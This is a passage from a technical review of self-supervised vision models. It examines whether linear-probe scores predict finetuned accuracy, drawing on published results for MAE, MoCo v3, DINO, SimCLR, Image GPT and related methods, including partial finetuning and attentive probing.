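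Probes need tuning as well. *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reports that probes trained by gradient descent are sensitive to the learning-rate schedule and may take many epochs to converge. With 1,000 images, even the shorter VTAB schedule made 1,280 passes through the data, so too little training was probably not the problem there. On the largest full dataset, the longer schedule made only about eight passes.

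### Autoencoders that finetuning did not rescue

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to each code and penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. A Wasserstein autoencoder applies this penalty only to the distribution of all the codes together, and Zhai and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. These methods predate masked image modelling and also learn by reconstruction, but they take the whole image as input.

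These four models had the lowest probe scores in the study. After finetuning, they scored between 31.9% and 37.5%, below the 42.1% from training from scratch. This suggests that they lacked good features, rather than having features that only finetuning could use. Even with the additional labels in the full datasets, the best of the four reached 66.8%, compared with 75.4% for training from scratch.

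The averages don't show that the variational autoencoder beat the from-scratch network on seven of the 19 tasks, five of them about scene structure. It was better at judging distance in rendered scenes (60.7% against 54.8%) and locating shapes (91.4% against 87.9%), but much worse at recognising textures (9.8% against 23.0%) and flowers (17.6% against 40.2%). Learning to reconstruct images probably taught it to locate things at the expense of recognising them.

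Image resolution confounds the comparison. The generative models received images of 128 by 128 pixels, because training them at higher resolution was too difficult, while the other networks, including the from-scratch baseline, received 224 by 224. Lost detail could explain part of the generative models' deficit on textures and flowers. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the study also counts BigBiGAN as a generative model, and BigBiGAN's encoder did about as well as the best self-supervised methods.

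A low probe score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is a good starting point for finetuning. The rotation network scored 46.8% and was a good starting point, while the variational autoencoder scored 28.4% and was a bad one, though the probe did rank the two correctly.

### Counting the labels that pretraining saves

Newell and Deng measured pretraining in saved labels. Let $a(n)$ be the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on $n$ labelled images, and $a_{ft}(n)$ the accuracy of the pretrained network after finetuning on $n$ images. Let $\hat n$ be the number of labels that training from scratch needs to catch up, so that $a(\hat n) = a_{ft}(n)$. The utility of pretraining is

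$$U(n) = \frac{\hat n}{n} - 1.$$

If a finetuned network reaches some accuracy with 100 labels and a network trained from scratch needs 500 to match it, then $U(100) = 500/100 - 1 = 4$, so pretraining saved four labels for every one used. If both networks need 100, the utility is zero. The utility can't be calculated when the finetuned network beats the best from-scratch score on record. If that best score took 100,000 labels, the largest utility that can be measured at $n = 50{,}000$ is 1.

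Newell and Deng rendered 3D models of ten kinds of object, such as chairs, lamps and aeroplanes, floating in empty space. They varied texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting to make 15 datasets, most with 240,000 images. They tested a small ResNet9 and a ResNet-50 on four tasks: identifying the object, estimating which way its top faced, labelling the parts of a scene with several objects, and estimating depth.

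They compared four kinds of pretraining: a variational autoencoder, rotation prediction and two contrastive methods. Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC) matches the brightness of an image to its colours. Augmented Multiscale Deep InfoMax (AMDIM) matches two altered views of an image, comparing intermediate layers as well as the output.

Newell and Deng probed the ResNet9 on eight of the datasets. AMDIM scored between 73.0% and 96.9% and had the highest score on seven of the eight. CMC scored 69.0% to 91.3%, and rotation scored 25.4% to 39.7%, where guessing would give 10%. But when they finetuned the networks to classify objects, AMDIM had consistently lower utility than both CMC and rotation, meaning it saved fewer labels.

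One likely reason is that a rotation network's output only has to encode which way up the image is. Its earlier layers may need to detect parts of objects to determine this, and finetuning can reuse those features. Goyal and colleagues saw something similar in their jigsaw network, where a linear classifier did better on the second-to-last stage (71.9) than on the last (64.8). With the supervised network, accuracy kept improving through the last stage. Newell and Deng also tried partial finetuning. When they froze all three blocks of the ResNet9 and trained only the top layers, the methods with the best probe scores lost the least accuracy. Some freezing helped with 100 to 250 labels, but full finetuning always gave the best accuracy in the end.

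For every method, utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as the number of labels grew. It neared zero while the from-scratch network was still improving. Newell and Deng took this as a sign that pretraining mainly regularises, meaning it keeps a network from overfitting a small training set. If pretraining helped the optimiser find solutions that training from scratch could not, some advantage should have remained with many labels.

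This limits how well finetuned scores can support the underrating argument. As with the ViT-B scores on ImageNet, when finetuned networks all score close to the from-scratch baseline, their scores are little evidence about their pretraining. Newell and Deng trained their probes on all the labels, at least 200,000 images, so their comparison of the two scores also mixes results from a large label set with results from small ones.

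Their summary that linear evaluation "does not correlate with finetuning performance" is also a strong claim to base on only four methods, whose ranking changed with the task. On the hardest version of the data, CMC did best at object classification and pose estimation, rotation at scene labelling, and AMDIM at depth estimation. The networks also differed in size, because CMC splits its network in two, which leaves it with about half the weights.

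AMDIM was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend a different architecture from the ResNet. Newell and Deng tested that architecture at a matched size. With the same AMDIM pretraining, it had a much better probe score than the ResNet-50 but a worse finetuned score, especially with many labels.

### Why the scores agree within one method

By contrast, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) found an almost linear relationship between the two scores in their SimCLR paper, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. They pretrained the same ResNet-50 for different lengths of time, from 50 to 3,200 epochs, then probed and finetuned each version. Longer pretraining helped more when they finetuned on a small fraction of the labels.

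In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with SimCLR v2 on ResNets of different depths and widths. They again found a linear relation between probed and finetuned accuracy, with a smaller slope when more labels were used for finetuning. Probed accuracy rises by 8.1 points from the smallest of their 13 networks to the largest. Finetuned accuracy rises by 17.0 points with 1% of the ImageNet labels, 11.7 with 10% and 6.8 with all of them. With all labels, the correlation between the two accuracies across the 13 networks is 0.99.

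That number is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper also lists each architecture's score when trained on the labels from scratch, and this correlates with finetuned accuracy at 0.96. Better architectures score higher under any protocol, so comparing architectures would show a strong relation even if probing revealed little about pretraining. The experiment with different training lengths is better evidence because it uses the same architecture throughout.

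A simple model reconciles these results with the disagreements between methods. Write $P$ for the probe score and $F$ for the finetuned score, and suppose that

$$F \approx c_m + b\,P,$$

where $c_m$ depends on the pretraining method $m$. Longer training or a larger network improves whatever the method teaches, and both scores rise along one line. A different training task changes how much of the useful information is available to a linear classifier, which moves the whole line up or down. Within a method, the probe then ranks models correctly. Between methods, a difference in $c_m$ can outweigh a difference in $P$.

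For SimCLR v2 with all labels, the best-fitting line has $b \approx 0.82$ and $c_m \approx 17.5$. MoCo v3, another contrastive method, had a probe score of 76.7% on ViT-B. The line predicts 80.6% after finetuning, and the actual score was 83.2%. For the masked autoencoder (MAE), which had a probe score of 68.0%, the line predicts 73.4%, and the actual score was 83.6%. Some of the error must come from applying a line for ResNets to ViTs with other finetuning recipes. But the line is off by 2.6 points for MoCo v3 and by 10.2 for MAE, so most of the error for MAE probably comes from the method. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* reports a similar mismatch on the very small ViT-Tiny. MoCo v3 led MAE by 32 to 59 points in all seven probing comparisons, but these scores did not reflect the finetuned results.

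A large gap between the linear probing and finetuning scores still does not prove that the pretrained features have quality the probe missed. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues also transferred their ResNet-50 to 12 other datasets and trained the same network from random weights on each. Four of the datasets show this pattern.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Finetuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
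| Car models | 50.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Bird species | 37.4 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.3 | 92.1 | 72.6 |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 80.5 | 84.1 | 67.3 |

On cars and birds, finetuning beat the probe by about 40 points, but training from random weights did just as well, so pretraining contributed nothing. On the two object datasets, pretraining added 17 to 20 points, and most of that gain already appeared in the probe score. The gap between the finetuning and probe scores was therefore a poor measure of what the probe had missed, because it was largest on cars and birds, where the pretrained weights didn't help.

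## The masked autoencoder experiments

Kaiming He and colleagues argued that their masked autoencoder (MAE) learns good features that a linear probe cannot use. They varied MAE's design and scored each version with both linear probing and finetuning. They also tried finetuning only the last few blocks, and finetuned whole models for object detection. A wide gap between the linear probing and finetuning scores can also appear when pretraining contributed nothing, as happened with SimCLR on cars and birds, so their argument depends mostly on the results from finetuning only the last few blocks.

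### How the method works

For each training image, MAE goes through these steps:

1. Cut the picture into 196 patches, turn each into a token, and add a positional embedding, a vector that encodes where the patch lies.
2. Shuffle the tokens and drop the last 75% of the list, which leaves 49.
3. Run the encoder, an ordinary ViT, on those 49 tokens.
4. Append 147 copies of the mask token, a single learned vector that stands for a missing patch. Undo the shuffle and add positional embeddings again, because the mask tokens would otherwise carry no information about their location.
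5. Run the decoder on all 196 tokens. It has 8 blocks of width 512, while ViT-L has 24 blocks of width 1024, and it needs 9% as much computation per token.
6. Turn each output into the 768 numbers that make up a patch (16 by 16 pixels in three colours), compute the mean squared error on the 147 hidden patches, and update both networks.

After pretraining, the researchers discard the decoder and run the encoder on all 196 patches of an image. A dummy token included with the patches during pretraining then serves as the class token.

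Neighbouring patches look alike, so a network could fill in a few missing ones by extending nearby lines and textures. Hiding three quarters of the image makes this shortcut much less useful.

The experiments below used 800 epochs of pretraining and plain pixel values. With these default settings, ViT-L scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after finetuning. MAE's higher ViT-L scores in the earlier accuracy table come from 1600 epochs of pretraining and normalised pixels, which are computed by subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

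### Design changes that moved only one score

He and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time. Their from-scratch baseline for ViT-L was 82.5%.

| Version of MAE (ViT-L) | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| Decoder with 1 block | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Decoder with 4 blocks | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| Decoder with 12 blocks | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| Decoder of width 128 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
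| Mask tokens in the encoder | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Normalised pixels as target | 73.9 | 85.4 |
| BEiT's patch codes as target | 71.6 | 85.3 |
| No cropping or flipping | 65.7 | 84.0 |
| Large blocks hidden, 75% of the image | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| Every fourth patch kept, on a grid | 66.0 | 84.0 |

Deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised the probe score by 8.0 points and the finetuned score by 0.1. The 0.1-point gain is probably noise. *Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* (2022), which introduces a related method called ConMIM, reports that repeating ConMIM's pretraining with different random seeds changes accuracy by about 0.1 points either way.

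The share of hidden patches had an even larger effect on the probe's score, which rose steadily from a low of 54.6% to 73.5% as the share increased to 75%. Finetuned accuracy was much less sensitive, and any share between 40% and 80% worked well.

The results from Kaiming He and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the two scores are "largely uncorrelated". Excluding the masking ratio experiments, the correlation is about 0.5 across the 19 distinct versions they list. It is about −0.5 across the nine decoder shapes and about 0.6 across the default and the ten versions that changed something else. The researchers chose these versions by hand, so the exact values mean little, but it is fairly clear that the scores tend to diverge when the decoder's shape changes, while poor targets, masks or augmentation tend to lower both.

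Later work on MAE also gives mixed evidence. *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023) trains a second network to choose which patches to hide. On a ViT-B pretrained for 800 epochs, this raised the probe score from 63.7% to 66.7%, but the finetuned score only from 83.26% to 83.32%. With 30% of the labels, the finetuned score still rose by only 0.19 points.

Within MAE, the linear probe can be a useful guide to finetuning performance, depending on what the researcher changes. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) found nearly identical trends for linear probing and finetuning in small MAEs with 192-dimensional features. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) started MAE pretraining with a 4-layer network and added layers until it had 24, the depth of a ViT-L. After about 160 epochs, the best of their three ways of adding layers scored 63.6%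 on the linear probe, against 60.3% for a network with all 24 layers from the start. They report that such gains can carry over to nonlinear probes and full finetuning.

### Why a deeper decoder helps the probe

He and colleagues explain the decoder result by arguing that an autoencoder's middle layers can represent objects and parts, but its last layers have to turn these back into colours and edges, which are of little use for naming the object. If the decoder has only one block, the encoder's last layers have to do some of this reconstruction. This affects linear probing because the probe uses features from the end of the encoder. A deeper decoder can take over the reconstruction and leave the encoder's output more abstract. Finetuning is less affected because it can retrain the encoder's last layers for recognition.

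The width results fit this explanation, since a narrow decoder also lowered the probe score and left finetuning unchanged. But decoder size probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Going from 8 decoder blocks to 12 brought no further improvement, and with the default decoder the probe still scored 11.4 points below finetuning. Either the encoder's last layers stay specialised however deep the decoder is, or something else keeps the classes from being linearly separable.

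The researchers attribute the effect of mask tokens to a different cause, a mismatch between the encoder's input during pretraining and afterwards. If the encoder receives mask tokens during pretraining, they make up most of its input, but the intact photographs it processes later contain none. Finetuning can adapt the network to intact photographs, whereas a linear probe has to use the encoder's output unchanged. BEiT's encoder receives mask tokens in pretraining, so this mismatch may partly explain its low probe scores.

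### Finetuning only the last blocks

If useful features sit just before a few specialised final layers, retraining only those final layers should be enough. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this by freezing most of the ViT-L and finetuning the remaining layers together with the classifier.

| Part of the MAE encoder that they trained | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (linear probe) | 73.5 |
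| Second half of the last block | 79.1 |
| Last block | 81.0 |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9 |

One block out of 24 recovered 7.5 of the 11.4 points, and four to six blocks brought the score close to full finetuning.

In the same test, MoCo v3, the contrastive method, scored 77.6% with a linear probe, 4.1 points ahead of MAE. MAE was ahead whenever one or more blocks were trainable, by 2.6 points with four blocks. From this, He and colleagues inferred that MAE's features are less linearly separable but stronger as nonlinear features, and that linear probing "misses the opportunity of pursuing strong but non-linear features".

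Some of the increase from 73.5% to 81.0% may come from the change in training recipe, because the researchers used their finetuning recipe for the partially finetuned models. They also tried 50, 100 and 200 epochs for each number of blocks and kept the best result, while they trained the linear probe for 90 epochs.

### How much of the gain is new learning

A more serious problem is the number of weights that training a block adds. Each ViT-L block has about $12 \times 1024^2$ weights, or 12.6 million, with $4 \times 1024^2$ in the attention step and $8 \times 1024^2$ in the small network that follows it. The linear classifier has $1024 \times 1000$ weights plus 1000 offsets, about 1.0 million in total. Training one block along with the classifier therefore trains 13 times as many weights as training the classifier alone, on the same 1.28 million labelled images. The block may have learned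 features that the frozen layers did not extract.

The half-block result helps here. The class token can take in information from the patches only in the attention step, which He and colleagues left frozen. They trained only the small network after it. The class token therefore entered the trained part as a fixed vector of 1,024 numbers, and the trained part was simply a nonlinear classifier on that vector. Those 1,024 numbers must then contain enough to name the right class at least 79.1% of the time. (The linear probe reads the vector one step later, after the pretrained small network has processed it, so the two scores don't start from exactly the same numbers.)

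This shows that the features contained class information that a linear classifier missed, but not that the features are strong. Raw pixels also contain the class information, and a ViT-L trained from scratch learns to extract enough of it to reach 82.5%. Calling frozen features strong requires evidence that they leave less work for the trained part than other features would.

The comparison with MoCo v3 provides some of that evidence. Both models are ViT-Ls finetuned on the same labels, and they have the same number of trainable weights when the same number of blocks is unfrozen. If extra weights and labels explained MAE's whole gain, MoCo v3 should have gained about as much and kept its lead. Instead, it fell 2.6 points behind. A lack of room to improve could explain why the lead shrank, but not why it reversed, since MoCo v3 started higher and finetuned ViT-Ls all end up in the mid-80s.

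But the comparison does not isolate the frozen features, because the trained block starts from its pretrained weights. MAE may be ahead because its last block is easier to retrain, even if the frozen blocks below it are no better than MoCo v3's. Putting an identical, randomly initialised block on top of each frozen network would separate the two explanations. He and colleagues also used lower learning rates for earlier layers, a setting taken from BEiT that may suit masked models better than contrastive ones. The comparison measures only the difference between the two models, so it does not show how many of MAE's 7.5 points come from new learning. Controls for the size of the probe address that question more directly.

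### Repeating the test on ViT-B

In *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2022) repeated the partial finetuning on ViT-B and included their own method, CMAE, which adds a contrastive loss to MAE. MoCo v3 again scored higher than MAE on the linear probe. The gap is 8.7 points in the linear probing scores that Xue and colleagues collected. With one block trained, CMAE beat MAE by 2.5 points and MoCo v3 by 3.8, so MAE was about 1.3 points ahead of MoCo v3. The reversal therefore also appears on the smaller network and in another group's experiments, though MAE's lead is smaller.

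CMAE outscored MAE by 5.9 points with a linear probe, 2.5 with one block trained and 1.1 with full finetuning. Linear probing ranked these two models in the same order as full finetuning, but with a much larger gap.

*Masked Image Modeling with Denoising Contrast* adds less evidence. Its method, ConMIM, hides patches and trains the network to match each hidden patch's features to those of the same patch in the full image, and to tell them apart from the features of the other patches. Finetuning only a few blocks of its ViT-B worked nearly as well as finetuning the whole network, but the experiment has no contrastive model for comparison. The paper also calls linear probing inapplicable to purely masked methods, but it cites the argument of He and colleagues for this and doesn't test it.

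### Fewer labels remove MAE's lead

All the partial finetuning results so far used the full ImageNet training set. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) ran the same kind of comparison on the 19 VTAB tasks, with 1,000 labelled images per task. It used two ViT-B networks, one pretrained with MAE and the other with MoCo v3.

| What they trained | Model | Ordinary photographs (%) | Satellite and medical (%) | Scene structure (%) |
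|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | MAE | 18.9 | 53.7 | 23.7 |
| | MoCo v3 | 67.5 | 81.1 | 30.3 |
| Classifier and last block | MAE | 58.4 | 78.3 | 47.6 |
| | MoCo v3 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 47.9 |
| Everything | MAE | 59.3 | 79.7 | 53.8 |
| | MoCo v3 | 72.0 | 84.7 | 52.0 |

When Jia and colleagues trained one block, MoCo v3 still led MAE by 13.9 points on photographs and 6.3 points on satellite and medical images, and the two scored almost the same on scene structure. MAE led only on scene structure, and only when they finetuned the whole model. These results contradict the claim that MAE's features are stronger once the classifier is nonlinear, at least as a general claim.

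The same table is good evidence that MAE's features are nonlinear. Training one block raised MAE's score on photographs by 39.6 points, and a block with 7 million weights probably could not have learned that much from 1,000 images without a lot of help from the frozen layers. Some of the rise may again come from the training recipe, since Jia and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the linear classifier and the AdamW optimiser for the block. The linear classifier's score of 18.9% is low enough to suggest that it trained badly.

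These tasks differ from ImageNet in more than the number of labels. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) kept ImageNet as the task and reduced the number of labels.

| MAE encoder | What they trained | 2 labels per class (%) | 5 per class (%) | About 13 per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Classifier only | 14.5 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B | Classifier and last block | 25.0 | 40.5 | 51.1 |
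| ViT-L | Classifier only | 22.1 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| ViT-L | Classifier and last block | 19.3 | 42.3 | 59.4 |

Training a block helped a lot, except for the ViT-L with two labels per class. With 13 labels per class, the ViT-L gained 10.8 points, more than the 7.5 points it gained with the full dataset. If the gain came mainly from learning new features from a million labels, it should have been much smaller with only 13 per class. The low-label results therefore strengthen the case that MAE's frozen layers hold class information that a linear classifier can't easily use.

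They also show that this information falls short of what a joint-embedding method provides. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a DINO ViT-B with the same patch size scored 51.9%, 61.4% and 67.0% in the three columns, 16 to 27 points higher than MAE's ViT-B with a trained block. MAE may be capable of higher scores, because Alkin and colleagues later reported 67.7% for its ViT-L with 1% of the labels (about 13 per class), but they also found that a joint-embedding model scored higher.

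For ViT-H, training the last block left accuracy at chance in all three columns, while the linear classifier reached 46.7% with 13 labels per class. Assran and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Chance accuracy looks more like a sign that training failed, so it is probably weak evidence about the features.

Adapting MAE doesn't always take millions of new weights. In prompt tuning, the researcher freezes the whole network and trains a few extra vectors that are fed in alongside the patch tokens. *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) improved this method and beat full finetuning of an MAE ViT-B on 19 of 24 tasks while training less than 0.4% as many weights. Jia and colleagues got much worse results from MAE with an earlier version, below those from training one block, so the outcome depends heavily on the method. Because prompts change what the frozen layers compute,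 their success shows that MAE is easy to adapt but is weaker evidence about what the unmodified output contains.

### Object detection

He and colleagues also finetuned their models to find and outline objects in photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset. They put each pretrained ViT into a detector called Mask R-CNN, trained all the weights, and searched for the best learning rate, regularisation and number of epochs for each model. The ConMIM researchers later reran the ViT-B comparison with 25 epochs for every model and tuned only the learning rate. The scores are average precision for the boxes around objects.

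| Pretraining | ViT-B, He and colleagues | ViT-L, He and colleagues | ViT-B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | – | 46.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 47.9 | 49.3 | – |
| MoCo v3 | 47.9 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| BEiT | 49.8 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| MAE | 50.3 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| SimMIM | – | – | 48.7 |

In the original experiments, MAE beat MoCo v3 by 2.4 points on ViT-B and by 4.0 on ViT-L, although MoCo v3 had the higher linear probing scores on ImageNet. BEiT tied with MAE on ViT-L despite a linear probing score far below those of the other two. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, ViT-L also scored higher on the ADE20K dataset with MAE (53.6) than with MoCo v3 (49.1).

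In the rerun, MAE still beats MoCo v3 on ViT-B, but by 0.7 points instead of 2.4. The rerun also includes a from-scratch baseline, which the original table lacked, and MAE scores only 1.5 points above it. SimMIM has the best score of the group, although it is tied for the lowest linear probing score among the five ViT-B models compared earlier. On the smaller ViT-S, the detector scored 38.9 with MAE pretraining, below the 43.1 it reached when trained from scratch.

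These scores measure MAE only as a starting point for finetuning, because every weight was trainable. They are still a good reason not to choose a detector's pretraining method by ImageNet probe score, especially for a large network.

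## Reading frozen features from other layers and from the patches

When He and colleagues retrained MAE's last block, some of the improvement may have come from new learning in that block. A stricter test keeps every pretrained weight frozen and changes only which of the network's outputs the classifier receives and how the researcher prepares them. A linear probe normally takes one vector from the end of the network, but the class information may be easier to use in an earlier layer, in certain patches, or after rescaling.

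### Image GPT and its middle layers

Image GPT, the next-pixel model of Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, has nearly the same architecture as the language model GPT-2. The researchers shrink each picture to between 32×32 and 64×64 pixels, reduce its colours to a palette of 512, and lay the pixels out row by row in one long sequence. Training maximises

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

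For the probe, they average the features over all pixel positions at a chosen layer.

In networks trained with labels, probe accuracy tends to rise through the last layer. In Image GPT, it rose until about the middle layer and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the best layer of iGPT-L, which has 1.4 billion weights, scored 96.3%. A probe on the last layer scored 2.4 points lower, making about two thirds more errors.

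Chen and colleagues suggest that Image GPT works in two phases. In the first, each position collects information from its surroundings to build a description of the image. In the second, the network uses that description to predict the next pixel. OpenAI's summary of the work compares this to an autoencoder with a narrow middle, which is designed to serve as the representation. Image GPT has the same width throughout, so researchers have to search for the best layer.

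On ImageNet, the best layer of iGPT-L scored 60.3% with 32×32 images and 65.2% with 48×48 images. The largest model, iGPT-XL, has 6.8 billion weights and was trained on 64×64 images, including 100 million extra images from the web. Its best layer scored 68.7%. Joining the features of five neighbouring layers raised this to 72.0% but made the classifier five times as large.

Finetuning still did better than probing the best layer. It brought iGPT-L to 66.3% at 32×32 and 72.6% at 48×48, which is 6.0 and 7.4 points above the probe. The same network trained from random weights at 48×48 reached 53.2%. That baseline is probably too low, since another group had reached 70.2% with a different architecture on smaller, 28×28 images.

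Chen and colleagues also made an early comparison between masked and other pretraining. They trained a second iGPT-L to predict a hidden 15% of the pixels from the rest, as the language model BERT does with words. On ImageNet at 32×32, a linear probe on this model's best layer scored 6 points lower than one on the best layer of the next-pixel model. After finetuning, the masked model scored 66.5% and the next-pixel model 66.3%. The gap between probing and finetuning was therefore about 12 points for the masked model, twice the gap for the next-pixel model.

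This comparison is better controlled than MAE against MoCo v3, because both models had the same architecture and training images. Both probes could use the best layer, so layer choice doesn't explain the difference. A mismatch between training and testing explains a little of the masked model's low score. It had trained only on images with missing pixels, so the researchers hid pixels at test time too. Voting over five random masks raised its ImageNet score by almost a point, but it did the same for the finetuned model.

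For MAE, moving to an earlier layer doesn't help a linear probe. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), by Psomas and colleagues, reports accuracies of 45.8% for block 6 of the ViT-B, 64.5% for block 9, 66.2% for block 10 and 67.7% for block 12, the last. This is probably because MAE has a separate decoder that does much of the conversion of features back into pixels. Image GPT, BEiT and SimMIM have no such decoder, and their best probe scores came from intermediate layers.

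### Weighting the patches

An attentive probe replaces the plain average of the patch tokens with a weighted one. Write $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the frozen patch tokens and $q$ for a trainable vector of the same length, the query. The probe computes

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(q \cdot z_j)}, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i z_i, \qquad \text{class scores} = W y.$$

The researcher trains $q$ and $W$ together on the labels. If $q$ is zero, every patch has weight $1/N$ and the probe simply averages the patch tokens. Otherwise, patches whose tokens point in the direction of $q$ get more weight.

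Since $W y = \sum_i a_i W z_i$, the class scores are a weighted average of the scores that the same linear classifier would give each patch separately. This simple version can therefore help only by giving more weight to informative patches, for example those on a bird rather than the sky behind it.

Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, used this version. On a ViT-B it adds 769 trainable weights to the 769,000 in the linear classifier. (One of the 769 is a constant, which cancels in the formula for $a_i$.)

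Other attentive probes use several queries, so that one can focus on a beak and another on a tail. In the version that Psomas and colleagues propose, a trainable matrix $V$ first transforms the tokens. They cut its output into as many slices as there are queries, and each query pools its own slice:

$$y_m = V_m \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{im} z_i.$$

The classifier receives all the slices joined together. With 32 queries on a ViT-B, the whole probe has 1.4 million weights, including the classifier.

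An earlier attentive probe, from the masked method Context Autoencoder, has about 3.1 million weights and more matrices than the probe from Psomas and colleagues. When they ran it on MAE's ViT-B, it scored 74.9%, compared with 75.6% for their own probe and 67.7% for a linear probe on the class token.

### Why MAE's class token is a poor summary

MAE's loss never uses the class token's final output, so nothing directly trains that token to describe the image. The token can still influence the loss because other tokens can attend to it, but the network can reconstruct patches well without a good summary of the image in that token. Joint-embedding methods such as DINO apply their loss to the class token itself, so the network can lower the loss only by collecting in that token whatever identifies the image.

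Przewięźlikowski and colleagues recorded how the class token distributes its attention in each block on the ImageNet validation images. In MAE, 40 to 50% of that attention goes to the class token itself, much more than in joint-embedding models.

They measured how evenly the rest of the class token's attention is spread across the patches with the entropy $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, where $a_i$ is each patch's share. Its maximum is $\ln 196 \approx 5.28$, when all 196 patches get equal shares. Averaged over the blocks, the entropy was 5.03 for MAE, 4.96 for SimMIM and 4.70 for DINO. An entropy of 5.03 corresponds to equal attention to about 153 patches, and 4.70 to about 110. The difference is larger in the later blocks, where DINO's class token becomes more selective and MAE's doesn't. MAE's class token is therefore close to a plain average of the whole image, including the background. With a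 linear probe, it scores only 2.0 points higher than that average, compared with 5.5 points for DINO's class token.

Finetuning MAE on labels made the class token's attention to patches about as selective as in the joint-embedding models. It also increased the share of the class token's attention that goes to itself, so a high share is probably not the problem. The more plausible cause is that, before finetuning, the attention to patches is spread evenly.

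### How much better pooling raises the scores

Psomas and colleagues ran their attentive probe on models from several families. The finetuned scores in the table are the ones each method's own researchers reported. BEiT v2 learned partly from CLIP, and iBOT combines a joint-embedding loss with masking.

| Model | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) | Finetuned (%) | Share of gap closed | Gap left (points) |
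|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | 47.4 | 64.6 | 80.6 | 52% | 16.0 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 50% | 8.0 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 | 33% | 6.6 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 | 42% | 18.7 |
| BEiT v2, ViT-B | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 45% | 3.3 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 9% | 5.0 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 9% | 4.8 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 | 24% | 2.6 |

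On ViT-B, attentive pooling adds 7.9 points to MAE's probe score and 0.5 to DINO's. MAE's probe gap is 10.4 points wider than DINO's with a linear probe, but 3.0 points wider with an attentive one. Most of the difference between their gaps on this test therefore came from how the features were read out.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller gains using a single-query probe. It raised MAE's ViT-B from 67.8% to 71.6% and its ViT-H from 77.0% to 78.1%. MoCo v3 stayed at 75.1%, and DINO fell from 76.6% to 75.2% because its class token was already better than any combination of patches this probe could produce.

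The gain depends on the linear score it starts from. SimMIM gains 13.6 points in the table, but the gain would be 8.4 if measured from the 56.7% linear score in the original SimMIM paper. In *Beyond [cls]*, pooling raises the score of CAPI, a newer masked method, from 76.2% with a linear probe to 82.4% with an attentive probe, a gain of 6.2 points. In the study by Psomas and colleagues, it raises CAPI's score from 81.5% to 83.6%, a gain of 2.1 points.

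*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* scores frozen models on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with many similar-looking species. Changing the readout reverses the models' ranking on this dataset.

| Frozen model | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 57.3 | 68.4 |
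| MAE, ViT-L | 51.8 | 76.3 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | 66.5 | 74.3 |

MAE's ViT-B goes from 20 points behind DINO to slightly ahead, and its ViT-L overtakes iBOT by 2 points. DINO gains 6.4 points and MoCo v3 gains 11.1, so joint-embedding models seem to benefit from selective pooling here, although Przewięźlikowski and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet results that such models don't need it. One possible reason is that telling species apart depends on small details, which a single vector for the whole image can easily lose.

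### Rescaling the features

Before training a linear probe, researchers often normalise each coordinate of the features by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Marks and colleagues found that this can raise probe accuracy considerably. The effect was strong for MaskFeat, a masked method that predicts the directions of edges in the hidden patches, and for SimSiam, a joint-embedding method, but DINO's score didn't change.

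The rescaling helps by speeding up gradient descent. A linear classifier can reach the same training loss without it, because its weights can absorb the rescaling.

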